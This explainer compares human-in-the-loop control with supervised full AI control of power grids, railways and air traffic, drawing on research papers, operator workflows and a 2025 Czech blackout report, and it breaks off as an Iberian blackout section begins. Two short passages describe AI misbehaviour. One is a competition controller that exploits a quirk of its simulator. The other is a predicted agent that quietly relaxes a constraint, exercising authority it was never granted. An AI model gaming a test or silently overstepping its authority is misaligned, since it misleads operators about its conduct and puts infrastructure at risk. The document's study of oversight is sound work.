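# Full AI-based control of critical infrastructure under human supervision, and how it differs from human-in-the-loop control

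## How power grids, railways and air traffic are operated

In full AI-based control of critical infrastructure, an artificial intelligence (AI) system decides how to run a power grid, a railway or a plant, and carries out its decisions without waiting for human approval. People set its goals and limits, watch what it does and can step in. Under human-in-the-loop control, no action takes effect until a person approves or performs it. Control rooms today mostly keep people in the loop. Operators make the important choices themselves, with help from computers and from automatic devices that contain no AI.

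The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system necessary for an essential service, meaning one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. Much of the research on AI control concerns power grids, railways and air traffic. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) compares the three with the help of organisations that run them. Their equipment has little in common, but the paper finds that their operators face similar decisions. Operators choose among a great many possible actions in limited time, using uncertain forecasts, and a choice that helps one objective often hurts another.

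### Relieving an overloaded line

Customers consume electricity the instant generators produce it, so a grid behaves much like a single machine. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes each of North America's four separate grids this way. Power spreads over every path open to it, and nobody can send it down one chosen line.

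Each power line has a thermal limit. Current heats the wire and makes it sag, and if it sags into a tree, it causes a short circuit. Protective equipment then disconnects the line, its power shifts to other lines, and those may overload in turn. Engineers call this chain of failures a cascade. The blackout of August 2003 started when three lines touched trees within a short time (Anderson, Kincic et al., 2024, *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*). It began in Ohio and spread through eastern Canada to New York and New England.

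Anderson and colleagues illustrate the operator's work with a case from a training simulator. Three parallel lines join Seattle and Renton on a fictional grid, and one of them is out of service. The operator's screen shows the other two at about 70 per cent of their thermal limits. The operator estimates that if one of these failed, the last line would have to carry the load of both, about 140 per cent of its limit, and would disconnect as well. The operator checks this with contingency analysis, a program that removes each piece of equipment in turn from a model of the grid and recalculates the flows. The program calculates a load of 134.8 per cent on the last line.

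A standard approximation accounts for the gap. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, write it as

new flow = old flow + *L* × flow on the lost line,

where *L* is the share of the lost line's power that lands on the surviving one. If both lines have the same rating and stand at exactly 70 per cent, a result of 134.8 implies an *L* of about 0.93. The remaining 7 per cent of the lost line's power finds other routes.

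The operator then looks for a remedy, starting with free ones such as switching a line in or out to change how power flows. If that fails, the operator turns to remedies that cost money, such as curtailing wind and solar output or redispatching, which means telling a generator on the sending side to produce less and one on the receiving side to produce more. The last resort is load shedding, which means disconnecting customers. Before acting, the operator tests the chosen remedy against the present state of the grid and against other possible failures, then submits it to a reliability coordinator, who oversees the wider region and must approve it. The control room can operate much of the equipment remotely, but a crew has to drive out and operate the rest by hand.

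Operators usually consider one remedy at a time rather than comparing many. Anderson and colleagues describe this with a model that the psychologist Gary Klein first developed for firefighters, in which experienced people recognise a familiar pattern, think of one action, imagine its effect, and consider another only if the first falls short. The method is fast, but it depends on the situation resembling something the operator has seen before.

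### Surviving the loss of any one element

Grid rules require operators to prepare for failures before they happen, which is why the Seattle–Renton operator worried about one that had not occurred. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which governs the operation of Europe's transmission grids, calls this rule the (N-1) criterion, where *N* stands for the grid with every element available. After the loss of any one element on a prescribed list of contingencies, typically a line, a transformer or a generator, the remaining elements must be able to carry the new flows within their limits. Two identical lines that form the only link between two places can therefore each carry no more than half their capacity, unless operators have a remedy ready.

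European grid companies must run a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. North American rules require an assessment every 30 minutes. Most companies there do one every five minutes so that they have time to repair the model if the software fails. In the western interconnection, which covers the western third of the continental United States and parts of Canada and Mexico, a single run can analyze more than 9,000 contingencies, including some double failures, such as the loss of two lines that share a tower.

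Operators can meet the (N-1) criterion with preventive or corrective actions, both of which European law calls "remedial actions". A preventive action changes the flows beforehand so that a failure would do no harm. A corrective action is prepared in advance but used only if the failure occurs. Corrective action is usually cheaper, because most contingencies never happen and a preventive redispatch costs money every time, but it must work before the overload spreads. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) notes that operators can switch a line quickly, whereas starting a generator can take hours. A remedy that relies on starting a generator therefore has to be preventive.

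The European regulation makes the same distinction. The passage reproduced in the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary* requires a grid company to act before a failure if it might not be able to prepare and activate a remedy in time, or if the disturbance could spread to the wider grid.

The most drastic preventive action is to cut off some customers deliberately before a collapse begins, as grid operators did when a storm hit Ohio in June 2022. Record heat had already loaded the grid heavily, and before the storm arrived, the regional coordinator cancelled 22 planned maintenance outages to keep more equipment in service. Winds of 80 to 90 miles per hour then knocked out more than 40 lines. Operators studied what the loss of five elements would do and called for 500 megawatts of load shedding to prevent a cascade.

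### The four steps of control

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes a way to decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It divides the work into four steps: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can choose how much of each step to automate, from none to all of it.

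By this measure, automation of the overload task is uneven. Sensors gather thousands of measurements every few seconds, contingency analysis does much of the interpretation, and remote control carries out many of the commands, but the choice of action is left almost entirely to the operator.

Elsewhere on the grid, machines perform all four steps without human involvement, and did so long before anyone proposed using AI. A protective relay measures the current in a line, compares it with a setting and opens a circuit breaker when the current is too high. It protects one piece of equipment without accounting for the neighbouring equipment that must then carry the load, so its setting matters. Under the US standard that FERC's *Order No. 733* (2010) addresses, owners must set relays to detect every fault without interfering with operators' efforts to keep the grid reliable.

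Frequency control is automatic too. When customers draw more power than generators supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its nominal 50 or 60 cycles per second. Some generators respond at once and halt the fall. Automatic generation control, a feedback system, then adjusts the output of other generators to restore the frequency. No operator could do this by hand. Grid companies also install remedial action schemes, which trigger a prepared response when voltage or frequency stays beyond a threshold for a set time.

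Railways have an equivalent in the signalling interlock, which prevents a signaller from giving two trains conflicting routes. The International Association of Public Transport grades train automation from 0 to 4. Grade 1 is manual operation with automatic protection, and grade 4 is unattended operation (Marot et al.). The grades measure how much people still do, not how intelligent the system is, and a train can run unattended on conventional control alone.

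Engineers wrote the rules for all this equipment in advance, for situations they foresaw. A relay, for example, has a threshold and one possible response, so inspectors can tell from its setting what it will do.

### How grid engineers, train dispatchers and air traffic supervisors choose

Marot and colleagues, who work for the French transmission company RTE, describe grid operators as highly trained engineers who have little software to suggest solutions. Operators explore remedies by hand, test them in a simulator and rely mainly on experience. An operator who moves to an unfamiliar part of the grid can take months to learn it.

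Delays, defects and short-notice repairs regularly disrupt train timetables. Dispatchers watch traffic around the clock and reschedule trains by changing their speed, path or platform. In a dense network, holding one train for a late connection can delay others far away and hours later, so dispatchers must also decide which trains to delay. They have minutes to decide after an accident or a technical failure, but may have a few hours for a temporary obstruction. They have somewhat more computer support than grid operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) cites the Swiss railway's Rail Control System, which monitors trains in real time and offers alternative routes, and an automatic dispatching assistant at German Railway.

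In air traffic management, each controller watches a block of airspace called a sector, and a supervisor decides when to split a busy sector between more controllers or merge quiet ones. Mussi and colleagues report that supervisors do this with information scattered across several platforms and no integrated tool to advise them. Supervisors plan some changes an hour or two ahead, for instance when the military is about to close part of the airspace, and make others within minutes, when a controller falls ill or an aircraft declares an emergency. Airlines, airports, air forces and the European network manager all have a stake in the result, but one person usually makes the final decision. Air traffic still depends on people more than power grids or railways do in one respect. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that the number of aircraft the airspace can hold is limited mainly by how much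 traffic its controllers can monitor.

### What an AI controller adds

An AI controller takes over deciding what to do when nobody has written a specific rule for the situation. On a power grid, the number of possible actions grows very quickly with the number of connections and substations involved. At a substation, where lines and generators meet, operators can usually attach each connection to either of two metal bars, and the arrangement affects how power flows through the network. A substation with *d* connections has 2^*d* arrangements, but half are mirror images of the other half, so ten connections give 512 distinct arrangements. Two such substations together give 512 × 512, or 262,144. An operator who considers one remedy at a time will never get to most of them.

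Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a controller for this kind of choice. The controller observes the state of the grid, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule that links states to actions, to increase its expected total reward. If each step without a blackout earns one point, the total reward measures how long the grid stays up. Early attempts fail constantly, so engineers train the controller in a simulator, where a blackout does no harm. Training is slow, but it is finished before the controller goes into service, and the trained policy can produce a decision almost at once.

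Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained controllers on a simulated grid of 14 substations. Even this small grid offered 405 switching actions, or 203 not counting mirror images. Each scenario covered four weeks in 8,064 five-minute steps. A controller that did nothing kept the grid running for an average of 10.5 per cent of that time, while the best one reached 98.43 per cent. The best controller used a method based on AlphaZero, a program for board games, and searched through simulated sequences of actions before choosing an action.

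One basic learning method survived only 1.1 per cent of the time, far worse than leaving the grid alone. The choice of reward also made a large difference. Rewarding survival alone gave the best result, while a reward that combined several objectives got the same kind of controller only a little over halfway through the scenarios. Training a controller therefore involves a good deal of human design, and a poorly designed controller can do worse than no controller at all. Real transmission grids have thousands of nodes, so a near-perfect score on 14 substations is only evidence that the method works in principle.

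The choice can also be automated without a learned decision rule. Krame Kadurha and colleagues built such a controller for a 2026 competition on a larger simulated grid, with 118 nodes. It generates candidate actions by optimisation, simulates the next ten minutes under each and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. It completed 189 of 208 test scenarios and placed among the top five entries. However, part of its design exploits a quirk of the competition. The simulated attacker cannot strike a region where one of its target lines is already disconnected, so the controller keeps certain lines disconnected on purpose. Storms are not limited in this way, and the competition result does not estimate how a real grid would fare.

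Control rooms have been slow to adopt such methods. Anderson and colleagues found in 2024 that few, if any, machine-learning tools for contingency analysis had reached utility control rooms, partly because the layout of the grid keeps changing and the training data go out of date. Where control rooms do use AI, it advises the operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as a source of real-time insights and recommendations for operators. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room, lets operators choose from a range of options, with the evidence for and against each, rather than recommending a single action.

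## What separates full AI-based control from human-in-the-loop control

GridOptions only advises operators at the Dutch transmission company TenneT, while some AI controllers act alone on simulated grids. Between these extremes, the AI may do most of the work but still need a person's approval, or it may act without approval unless a person objects. AI4REALNET, an EU- and Swiss-funded research project, sorts the possibilities into three modes for power grids, railways and air traffic. Its members include TenneT, RTE and the German and Swiss railways.

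### Who does what in the three AI4REALNET modes

Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who set out the project's framework, distinguish the modes by who performs each of the four steps of control.

In AI-assisted full human control, the AI gathers and interprets information and may suggest a decision, but only the operator carries it out. For example, the AI might point to a heavily loaded line and indicate where a good remedy is likely to lie.

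In joint human-AI decision-making, the person and the AI can each observe, decide and act independently, so both have to know who is doing what, when and how. If an operator redispatches a generator while the AI switches a line to relieve the same overload, the two actions together may overload another part of the grid. The project also uses this mode for co-learning, in which the person and the AI learn from watching each other. For co-learning, Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that the AI may have to act less and issue specific advice, which the operator can accept, reject or modify.

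In full AI-based control, the AI performs all four steps. It works through "autonomous primitives", simple functions whose purpose an operator can understand without knowing how they work internally. The operator combines these functions to carry out a task and ideally never has to intervene within one. If something fails, the system must be able to fall back to lower levels of automation, where a person can control it in the finest detail.

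| Step | AI-assisted full human control | Joint human-AI decision-making | Full AI-based control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Mostly the AI | Both | AI |
| Interpreting it | Mostly the AI | Both | AI |
| Choosing an action | Person, sometimes from the AI's suggestions | Either | AI |
| Carrying it out | Person | Either | AI |

One common design has no obvious place in this table because the four steps describe the work, not who must permit it. In this design, the AI chooses a remedy, prepares the command, waits for an operator to confirm it, and then carries it out. The AI performs all four steps, as in the right-hand column, but it cannot carry out the command without the operator's confirmation.

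### What happens if the person does nothing

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) sorts human oversight into four modes by what the AI may do without a person's approval. In the human-in-the-loop mode, the system cannot take a high-impact action until a person approves it. In the human-on-the-loop mode, it runs by itself while a person monitors it and can interrupt it, override it or take back control. In the human-out-of-the-loop mode, it runs without routine human involvement but within preset safety constraints. In the human-in-command mode, people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds at which the AI must refer a problem to them.

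Each mode suits different tasks. Sharma and Pursiainen assign balancing within milliseconds to fully automated systems, because people are physically too slow for it. They assign steady operation to human-on-the-loop control. They want human approval for restoring service after an outage, where a mistake could cause major harm, and human command for crises nobody planned for. An infrastructure may switch between modes or use several at once. Grids already use several at once, since protective relays act alone while operators decide on redispatch.

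For Sharma and Pursiainen, the crucial distinction is between human-on-the-loop and human-in-the-loop control, because human approval is part of the decision only in the latter. The difference shows when the responsible person does nothing, perhaps because another alarm has taken their attention. If the action does not happen, the system needs approval and the person is in the loop. If it happens anyway, the person is supervising, as in full AI-based control under human supervision.

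Supervised and unsupervised systems both act when nobody responds, so the test does not distinguish them. The difference is that somebody is watching the supervised system and could still stop or reverse the action in time.

### One overloaded line under each arrangement

The Seattle–Renton case can show the difference. Suppose the failure that the operator feared has happened, and the last of the three lines now carries about 135 per cent of its limit. Suppose also that the line will disconnect after 20 minutes, and that switching at a nearby substation would relieve it but takes two minutes. Mussi and colleagues call the latest useful moment to start an action the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the action's lead time. Here it is minute 18. (The 20 minutes and the two minutes are invented for the example.)

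| Arrangement | What the AI and the operator do | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted human control | The AI warns of the overload and lists remedies. The operator picks one and does the switching. | The line disconnects at minute 20. |
| Approval (human-in-the-loop) | The AI picks a remedy and prepares the command, then sends it once the operator confirms. | The line disconnects at minute 20. |
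| Joint decision-making | The operator and the AI divide the problems between them. | It depends on who took this line. |
| Supervision (human-on-the-loop) | The AI switches at once and reports it. The operator can stop or reverse the switching. | The AI's remedy takes effect. |
| Fully automated (human-out-of-the-loop) | The AI switches at once. Nobody is watching. | The AI's remedy takes effect. |
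| Human-in-command | Managers decided beforehand that the AI may switch lines but may not disconnect customers. | It depends on whether their rules also require approval. |

Joint decision-making can fall on either side of this distinction, depending on how the AI and the operator divide the work. If the AI is handling an overloaded line while the operator deals with a voltage problem elsewhere, the AI is acting under supervision. If the tasks are reversed, the operator is controlling the line by hand. In the worst case, each leaves the line to the other, which is why Leyli-abadi and colleagues require two-way communication.

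Human command can also be combined with the other modes, although Sharma and Pursiainen list it beside them. It concerns what people decide in advance, whereas approval and supervision concern what happens when the AI acts. A supervised AI controller normally has both command and supervision. Even in a crisis, someone must already have decided whether the AI may act within its set limits when no one answers.

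The table assumes that the AI has found a good remedy. If its switching would instead overload a second line and the operator is inattentive, the approval system still loses the first line at minute 20 but doesn't overload the second. The supervised system relieves the first line and overloads the second. An operator's failure to respond therefore does harm under approval when the AI is right, and under supervision when the AI is wrong. The safer arrangement depends on how often the AI errs, how often people fail to respond in time, and how much damage each failure does.

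### Cases near the line

A system with a timed veto announces at minute 1 that it will switch at minute 6 unless the operator objects. This is supervision with advance notice, because the switching goes ahead even if a busy operator misses the message. It resembles approval in that the operator sees the action first and can refuse it. The notice is more useful if it leaves time to test the remedy in a simulator. If the proposal instead lapsed at minute 6 when nobody answered, it would be approval with an expiry time, though the operator's screen might differ only in the caption beside the countdown.

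Mussi and colleagues describe a proposed air traffic management system in which the AI does nearly everything and a person keeps the authority. The system monitors traffic, predicts when supervisors will need to split or merge sectors, and displays possible layouts on a map. At low levels of automation, the supervisor evaluates the recommendations, asks for explanations and adjusts them. Under "management by consent", the AI carries out its plan once the supervisor approves. Under full automation, the supervisor can only revise the layout after the AI has put it into effect.

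Mussi and colleagues count management by consent among the higher levels of automation, which is fair because the AI predicts, plans and executes. By the do-nothing test, however, it is human-in-the-loop control, because the sectors stay as they are until the supervisor agrees. Under full automation, the supervisor is not asked first and can only revise a split afterwards. This is a poor substitute for refusing it, because splitting a sector means that one controller hands aircraft over to another, and undoing the split requires a further handover.

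Batch approval is harder to classify because one click can release many actions, as when control-room staff in Great Britain send dispatch instructions to many units together. If a person approves a fixed list, they have approved every action on it, however briefly they inspected it. If they instead tell the AI to keep a power line below 90 per cent of its limit for the next hour, the AI will choose its actions after the click. The person has then set an operating limit without approving any of those actions, and can only supervise for the rest of the hour.

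*A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, draws a similar boundary. In "approval closure", a person checks the agent's plans at certain points over minutes or hours, which the paper considers suitable for rescheduling generation during the day. In "envelope closure", decisions come too fast for such checks, so the person sets bounds on the agent's behaviour and the agent escalates the matter if its behaviour goes outside them. The paper suggests this for voltage control and for scheduling storage.

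Batch approval is awkward, according to the same paper, because authorisation in energy systems traditionally covers one action at a time, such as an order, a switching step or a new setting, whereas an AI agent receives a goal and works out the actions itself. If no solution satisfies all its constraints, the agent may relax one and solve the easier problem, and an operator who approves the solution may not realise that it did so. Zhang and colleagues call this "exercising an authority never granted". They offer it as a prediction, since the few prototypes they know of still run on simulators.

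The framework also includes a case in which supervision exists only in name. An agent that pools many small generators and batteries may sign market commitments with other parties. Nobody can withdraw a signed commitment, and people can only audit it later. A supervisor who can watch every transaction but cannot stop any is effectively out of the loop.

If an operator approves actions without reading them, the test still classes the system as human-in-the-loop, because nothing happens until the operator clicks. In practice, though, the AI has made the decision. The test identifies who has authority, but not whether they use it. Approval records can help reveal when they don't, since an operator who approves a ten-step switching plan in two seconds has not checked it. If the control room installs a script that clicks "approve" after a minute, the system is no longer human-in-the-loop under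 the test, because the action now happens when the operator does nothing.

### The same algorithm with different authority

None of these distinctions depends on how the AI works. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) took an agent they had trained for fully autonomous control and required a human to approve its actions.

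The agent combines an optimiser for redispatch with a switching policy trained using a modified version of AlphaZero. In its autonomous form, it won a 2022 competition on a simulated grid of 118 substations. Its survival rate was 82 per cent, against 75 per cent for a controller that could only redispatch, and it cut the cost of redispatch by 60 per cent.

In the approval version, a monitoring program watches the grid and calls the agent when, for example, it expects a line to exceed its thermal limit. The agent searches through actions and sequences of actions and gives the operator a ranked list of the best ones. The operator can simulate how each suggestion would affect power flows, and the system also checks whether the grid would survive a further failure. When the operator confirms a suggestion, the system applies it and the monitoring program continues from the new grid state. The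 agent produces its suggestions in less than three seconds, so most of the delay comes from the human review. Fuxjäger and colleagues left the final decision to the operator to preserve human control and accountability.

Another of their experiments shows what may depend on that decision. They had the agent plan a set of switching actions, then changed the wind power that the plans were based on. In two variants they raised or lowered all wind output by 10 per cent, and in two others they raised it by 25 per cent in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25 per cent in the other. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made it much worse, with overloads that the paper calls potentially disastrous.

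An agent with authority to act would have carried out those harmful actions unless an operating limit blocked them. An operator with a veto could have refused them, but only after learning that they depended on an accurate wind forecast. The assistant did not yet provide that analysis, though Fuxjäger and colleagues were considering adding it. Approval protects the grid only to the extent that the operator knows, or can find out, something the AI has not taken into account.

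People can also steer the agent without judging its individual actions. Fuxjäger and colleagues gave it a setting between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly it should favour switching over redispatch. In tests on about 245 simulated days with congestion, the agent at 0.5 needed about 20 per cent as much redispatch as the redispatch-only version and 57 per cent as many switching operations as the switching-only version. It left less than half a per cent of the original congestion. An operator could use this setting to shape the list of proposals, and a supervisor could use it to tune an agent that acts alone.

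GridOptions instead uses an optimiser to find a varied set of plans for the next 24 hours, each striking a different balance between objectives. The developers' paper, *GridOptions Tool* (2024), reports that its switching plans significantly improve on the strategies operators already knew. TenneT nonetheless uses it only for AI-assisted full human control, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues would consider more advanced modes only after the tool has been shown to be reliable, robust and explainable enough. A Delft thesis written with TenneT, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, likewise places GridOptions and similar tools in "assistance mode".

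GridOptions is designed to let the operator choose between, for example, a simple plan that leaves a line fairly full and a complicated one that relieves it further. For the tool to act alone, even with a good optimiser, somebody would have to decide in advance how to weigh simplicity against relief. Moving from approval to supervision therefore means that people make some judgements earlier, when they know less about the situation.

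Control rooms usually use AI only for advice, but Switzerland's transmission company, Swissgrid, now lets an AI tool called the Optimizer activate control energy, the reserve power used when generation and consumption drift apart. According to Steiner's article for the company, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the Optimizer began as a decision-support tool. Control-room staff were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time, and Swissgrid brought in interns to help them use it more often. Between January and May 2025, the company turned it into an autopilot that decides which control energy the grid needs and activates it automatically. Operators keep an overview and regularly check the results.

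Swissgrid's project page *Optimizer Autopilot* describes two of the decisions the software makes. It uses manually activated reserves first, so that the automatic ones remain available for critical situations, and it looks for the cheapest market to buy in. Operators used to make these choices, often without time to analyse all the data. Swissgrid describes the result as faster, more precise and cheaper, but neither account reports how often operators intervene or how often the autopilot chooses badly.

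### From ten levels of automation to three kinds of loop

Engineers were classifying ways to divide control between humans and machines decades before anyone trained an AI to run a power grid. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, including human supervision of machines that could do part of a task alone. It proposed a ten-level scale of automation that became the standard reference.

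In the 2000 version by Parasuraman and colleagues, the computer offers no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first. It then always informs the person at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

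The do-nothing test divides this scale between levels 5 and 6. GridOptions belongs at about level 3, management by consent at level 5, the timed veto at level 6, and the Swiss autopilot at level 7 or above. In a control room, the step from 5 to 6 changes more than its size on the scale suggests, because the system no longer needs a person to act before it goes ahead.

A single scale also mixes different kinds of work that the four-step model separates. Critics have objected that such scales imply that more automation must mean less human control. Management by consent is a counterexample, since it combines extensive automation with a human decision.

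In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex plants, agree that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and so may fail to predict what happens in practice. A level on the scale therefore describes what a design permits. For example, an approval system whose operators click without reading is at level 5 by design but works much like level 7.

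Newer autonomy scales focus more on authority. Zhang and colleagues propose six levels, from no adoption to supervised autonomy, each defined by what people have authorised the agent to do. At the first level above no adoption, the agent may only retrieve information. At higher levels, it may pose certain kinds of problem, then relax certain constraints without executing the result, and later act within agreed limits. Zhang and colleagues want engineers to treat the level like the setting on a protective relay and revalidate it whenever the agent's tools or memory change. Nobody has yet tested the scheme on a working grid. Regulators have also written their own autonomy levels.

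The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" spread largely through the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2012, Human Rights Watch used them for weapons that attack only on a human command, weapons that select and attack targets while a person can override them, and weapons that do so without human involvement, respectively. The same distinction applies to infrastructure, but waiting for approval has different consequences there. If nobody authorises a weapon to fire, the target can usually be reconsidered later. An overloaded power line can fail before anyone approves a response, and the resulting blackout may be as hard to reverse as a wrong command. Requiring human approval is therefore a less obvious safeguard for a grid than for a weapon.

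Practitioners seem to expect a gradual shift. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, participants agreed almost unanimously that human-in-the-loop control is today's default, and many anticipated a move towards human-on-the-loop control. One participant supported starting with human approval in the energy industry and wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows. Another, who worked on defence surveillance, could not do this because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. The study did not test whether the shift would be safe.

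### Disagreement over the words

Writers use these terms inconsistently, and some call any human involvement "human-in-the-loop". *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies the term to a dispatch system that runs a grid autonomously while the load is stable, then raises an alarm and hands authority to a human dispatcher when a fault occurs. By the do-nothing test, the dispatcher supervises in normal conditions and controls the grid manually after a fault, but never approves the AI's actions. Mussi and colleagues also use the term loosely when they call for a "human-in-the-loop design" to keep final decisions "under human supervision". This could mean that humans must approve the AI's actions or that they must be able to override them.

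"Human-in-command" has two nearly opposite meanings. Sharma and Pursiainen use it when people set the strategy and leave the AI to work within it. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025), a paper on customer service, uses it when a person must review and approve every action before the system takes it. A company that promised to keep humans in command of its grid could mean either.

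*AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations*, the AI4REALNET project's official entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, uses "human-in-the-loop" only for co-learning and lists autonomous AI under human supervision separately. Politecnico di Milano, one of the project's members, describes the autonomous mode as "trustworthy (human certified) full AI-based control". Certification adds a human decision before the system enters service, but it does not specify what the AI and its supervisors may each do once the system is running.

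The project's publications describe the human's role in two different ways. In the framework of Leyli-abadi and colleagues, a person orchestrates autonomous functions, and CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* similarly refers to a human "director". Mussi and colleagues describe a railway system that monitors trains and tracks, detects problems, decides on changes and executes them. Its supervisors review performance and adjust parameters, such as which trains have priority and how long a delay must be before the system reacts. In the project's earlier position paper, *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (2024), Mussi, Losapio and colleagues describe a person who constantly monitors the system, changes its configuration and identifies when it needs retraining.

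In both versions, the AI chooses and carries out individual actions without approval, so both qualify as full AI-based control at that level. They differ in whether an operator must start each new function. An orchestrating operator on a grid might start a function that relieves one region and then decide whether to start another for its neighbour. If that operator stops responding, the function already running continues, but the next one never starts. The railway system would go on rescheduling trains under the last settings it received, even if its operator stopped responding.

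## When events move faster than people can respond

Human approval protects a grid only if a person can give it in time. Someone or something has to detect the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out before the damage occurs:

detection + understanding + decision + execution ≤ time until the deadline.

Execution includes the time an action needs to take effect (its lead time), so the first three steps must be finished by what Mussi and colleagues call the last time to decide. An AI can speed up detection and the search for a remedy, but under human-in-the-loop control a person must still review its proposal by then.

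### How long an overheating line leaves

The time available to relieve an overloaded line depends on how fast the wire heats up. Suppose the air is at 30 °C and the wire settles at its 80 °C limit when it carries its full rated load. The wire's temperature rise above the air grows with the square of the current, so at 70 per cent load it settles at 30 + 50 × 0.7², or 54.5 °C. If another line fails and the load jumps to 135 per cent, the wire heats up towards 30 + 50 × 1.35², or about 121 °C.

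It does not get there at once. If the wire has a time constant of 15 minutes, its temperature after *t* minutes is roughly

121 − 66.6 × e^(−*t*/15),

which reaches 80 °C after 7.2 minutes. Switching at a nearby substation takes two minutes, so the last time to decide is 5.2 minutes after the overload begins. An operator who needs one minute to notice the alarm, two to understand it and two to choose a remedy has only seconds to spare. (The figures are invented, and the model ignores changes in wind and sun.)

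| Load before the failure | Wire reaches 80 °C after | Last time to decide on switching (2-minute lead time) | Last time to decide on redispatch (10-minute lead time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 7.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes after the failure | 2.8 minutes before the failure |
| 90 per cent | 3.1 minutes | 1.1 minutes after the failure | 6.9 minutes before the failure |

Redispatch comes too late in both rows unless the operator orders it as a preventive action, before anything has gone wrong. Switching still works as a corrective action, but an operator who needs five minutes will miss the deadline if the line was already at 90 per cent. An AI that detected the overload and proposed a remedy within seconds would leave the operator about five minutes to review it in the upper row and one minute in the lower. The operator could approve the remedy in either case, though a one-minute review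 can't be very thorough.

### Eight minutes on the Czech grid

On 4 July 2025, Czech grid operators ran out of time to deal with an overloaded power line. This account comes from an expert panel convened under European rules and appears in *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025), a report from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies.

At 11:51:08 a broken wire took a 400-kilovolt line out of service. Contingency analysis had predicted that this would load a smaller line, V208, to 98.2 per cent of its limit, which was acceptable. But power plants in the area also lost output unexpectedly, so replacement power had to flow in from outside. By 11:52, V208 was at 126 per cent, and it later reached 143 per cent.

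The operators first used a simulator to look for a switching action, but found none that worked as conditions got worse. They judged that redispatch would take too long. At 11:59:44 they switched V208 off to save it from permanent damage. Its power moved to a connection at another substation, where a relay opened three seconds later. The area's last link to the grid disconnected 73 milliseconds after that. The area, now about 1,800 megawatts short of power, collapsed within 780 milliseconds, and the country lost 28 per cent of its electricity consumption.

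The operators had difficulty understanding the problem throughout. They could not identify which generators had lost output, partly because some send no real-time data to the transmission company. One large unit was producing nothing after a boiler failure, yet its circuit breaker was still closed. The operators telephoned to ask about it at 11:58:25, just over a minute before they switched off V208. The current on V208 had also exceeded the range of its sensors, so the control system was using an estimate.

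An AI controller could have searched through switching actions much faster, but it would have had the same gaps in its data, and there may have been no effective action to find. If an AI had switched off V208 on its own authority, its supervisor would also have had three seconds to notice the mistake and reverse it. When actions have such fast consequences, people have to rely mainly on the operating limits they set beforehand.

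### From milliseconds to hours

The same report gives a sense of how widely response times vary on one grid.

| Time | What happens | Who or what responds |
|---|---|---|
| About 80 milliseconds | Protection disconnects a short circuit | Relay and circuit breaker |
| 3 seconds | A relay waits this long before opening an overloaded connection | Relay |
| Up to 5 seconds | Power plants detect a frequency deviation and change how they regulate their speed | Automatic plant controls |
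| 1 minute | Software rechecks whether generators would stay in step with the grid after a fault | Software, for the operators |
| About 8 minutes | Operators try to relieve V208 | People |
| Up to 3 hours | A transformer may run at 120 per cent of its rating | People |

Nobody could approve the responses in the first three rows one at a time. In the last row, an operator could consult colleagues and simulate several remedies with time to spare. Operators could not follow a rule that required approval for every action on the grid, but giving AI authority over every action because some are urgent would remove people from decisions they have hours to make.

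Railways have a similar division. *On Some Aspects of Distributed Control Logic in Intelligent Railways* (2026) proposes one controller that stops trains and prevents collisions, with a response time of milliseconds, and a separate, slower one that optimises speeds and timetables. The dispatcher's work belongs with the slower one. Dispatchers and air traffic supervisors usually have at least some minutes to decide. A dispatcher who needs longer can often hold a train at a signal, though this delays it, but aircraft cannot stop and wait. A person can therefore usually approve these decisions when they come one at a time. The case for letting an AI make them alone needs a reason other than lack of time, such as the number of decisions.

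### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Voltage can get out of control much faster than a wire heats up. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. When voltage is too high, operators can connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

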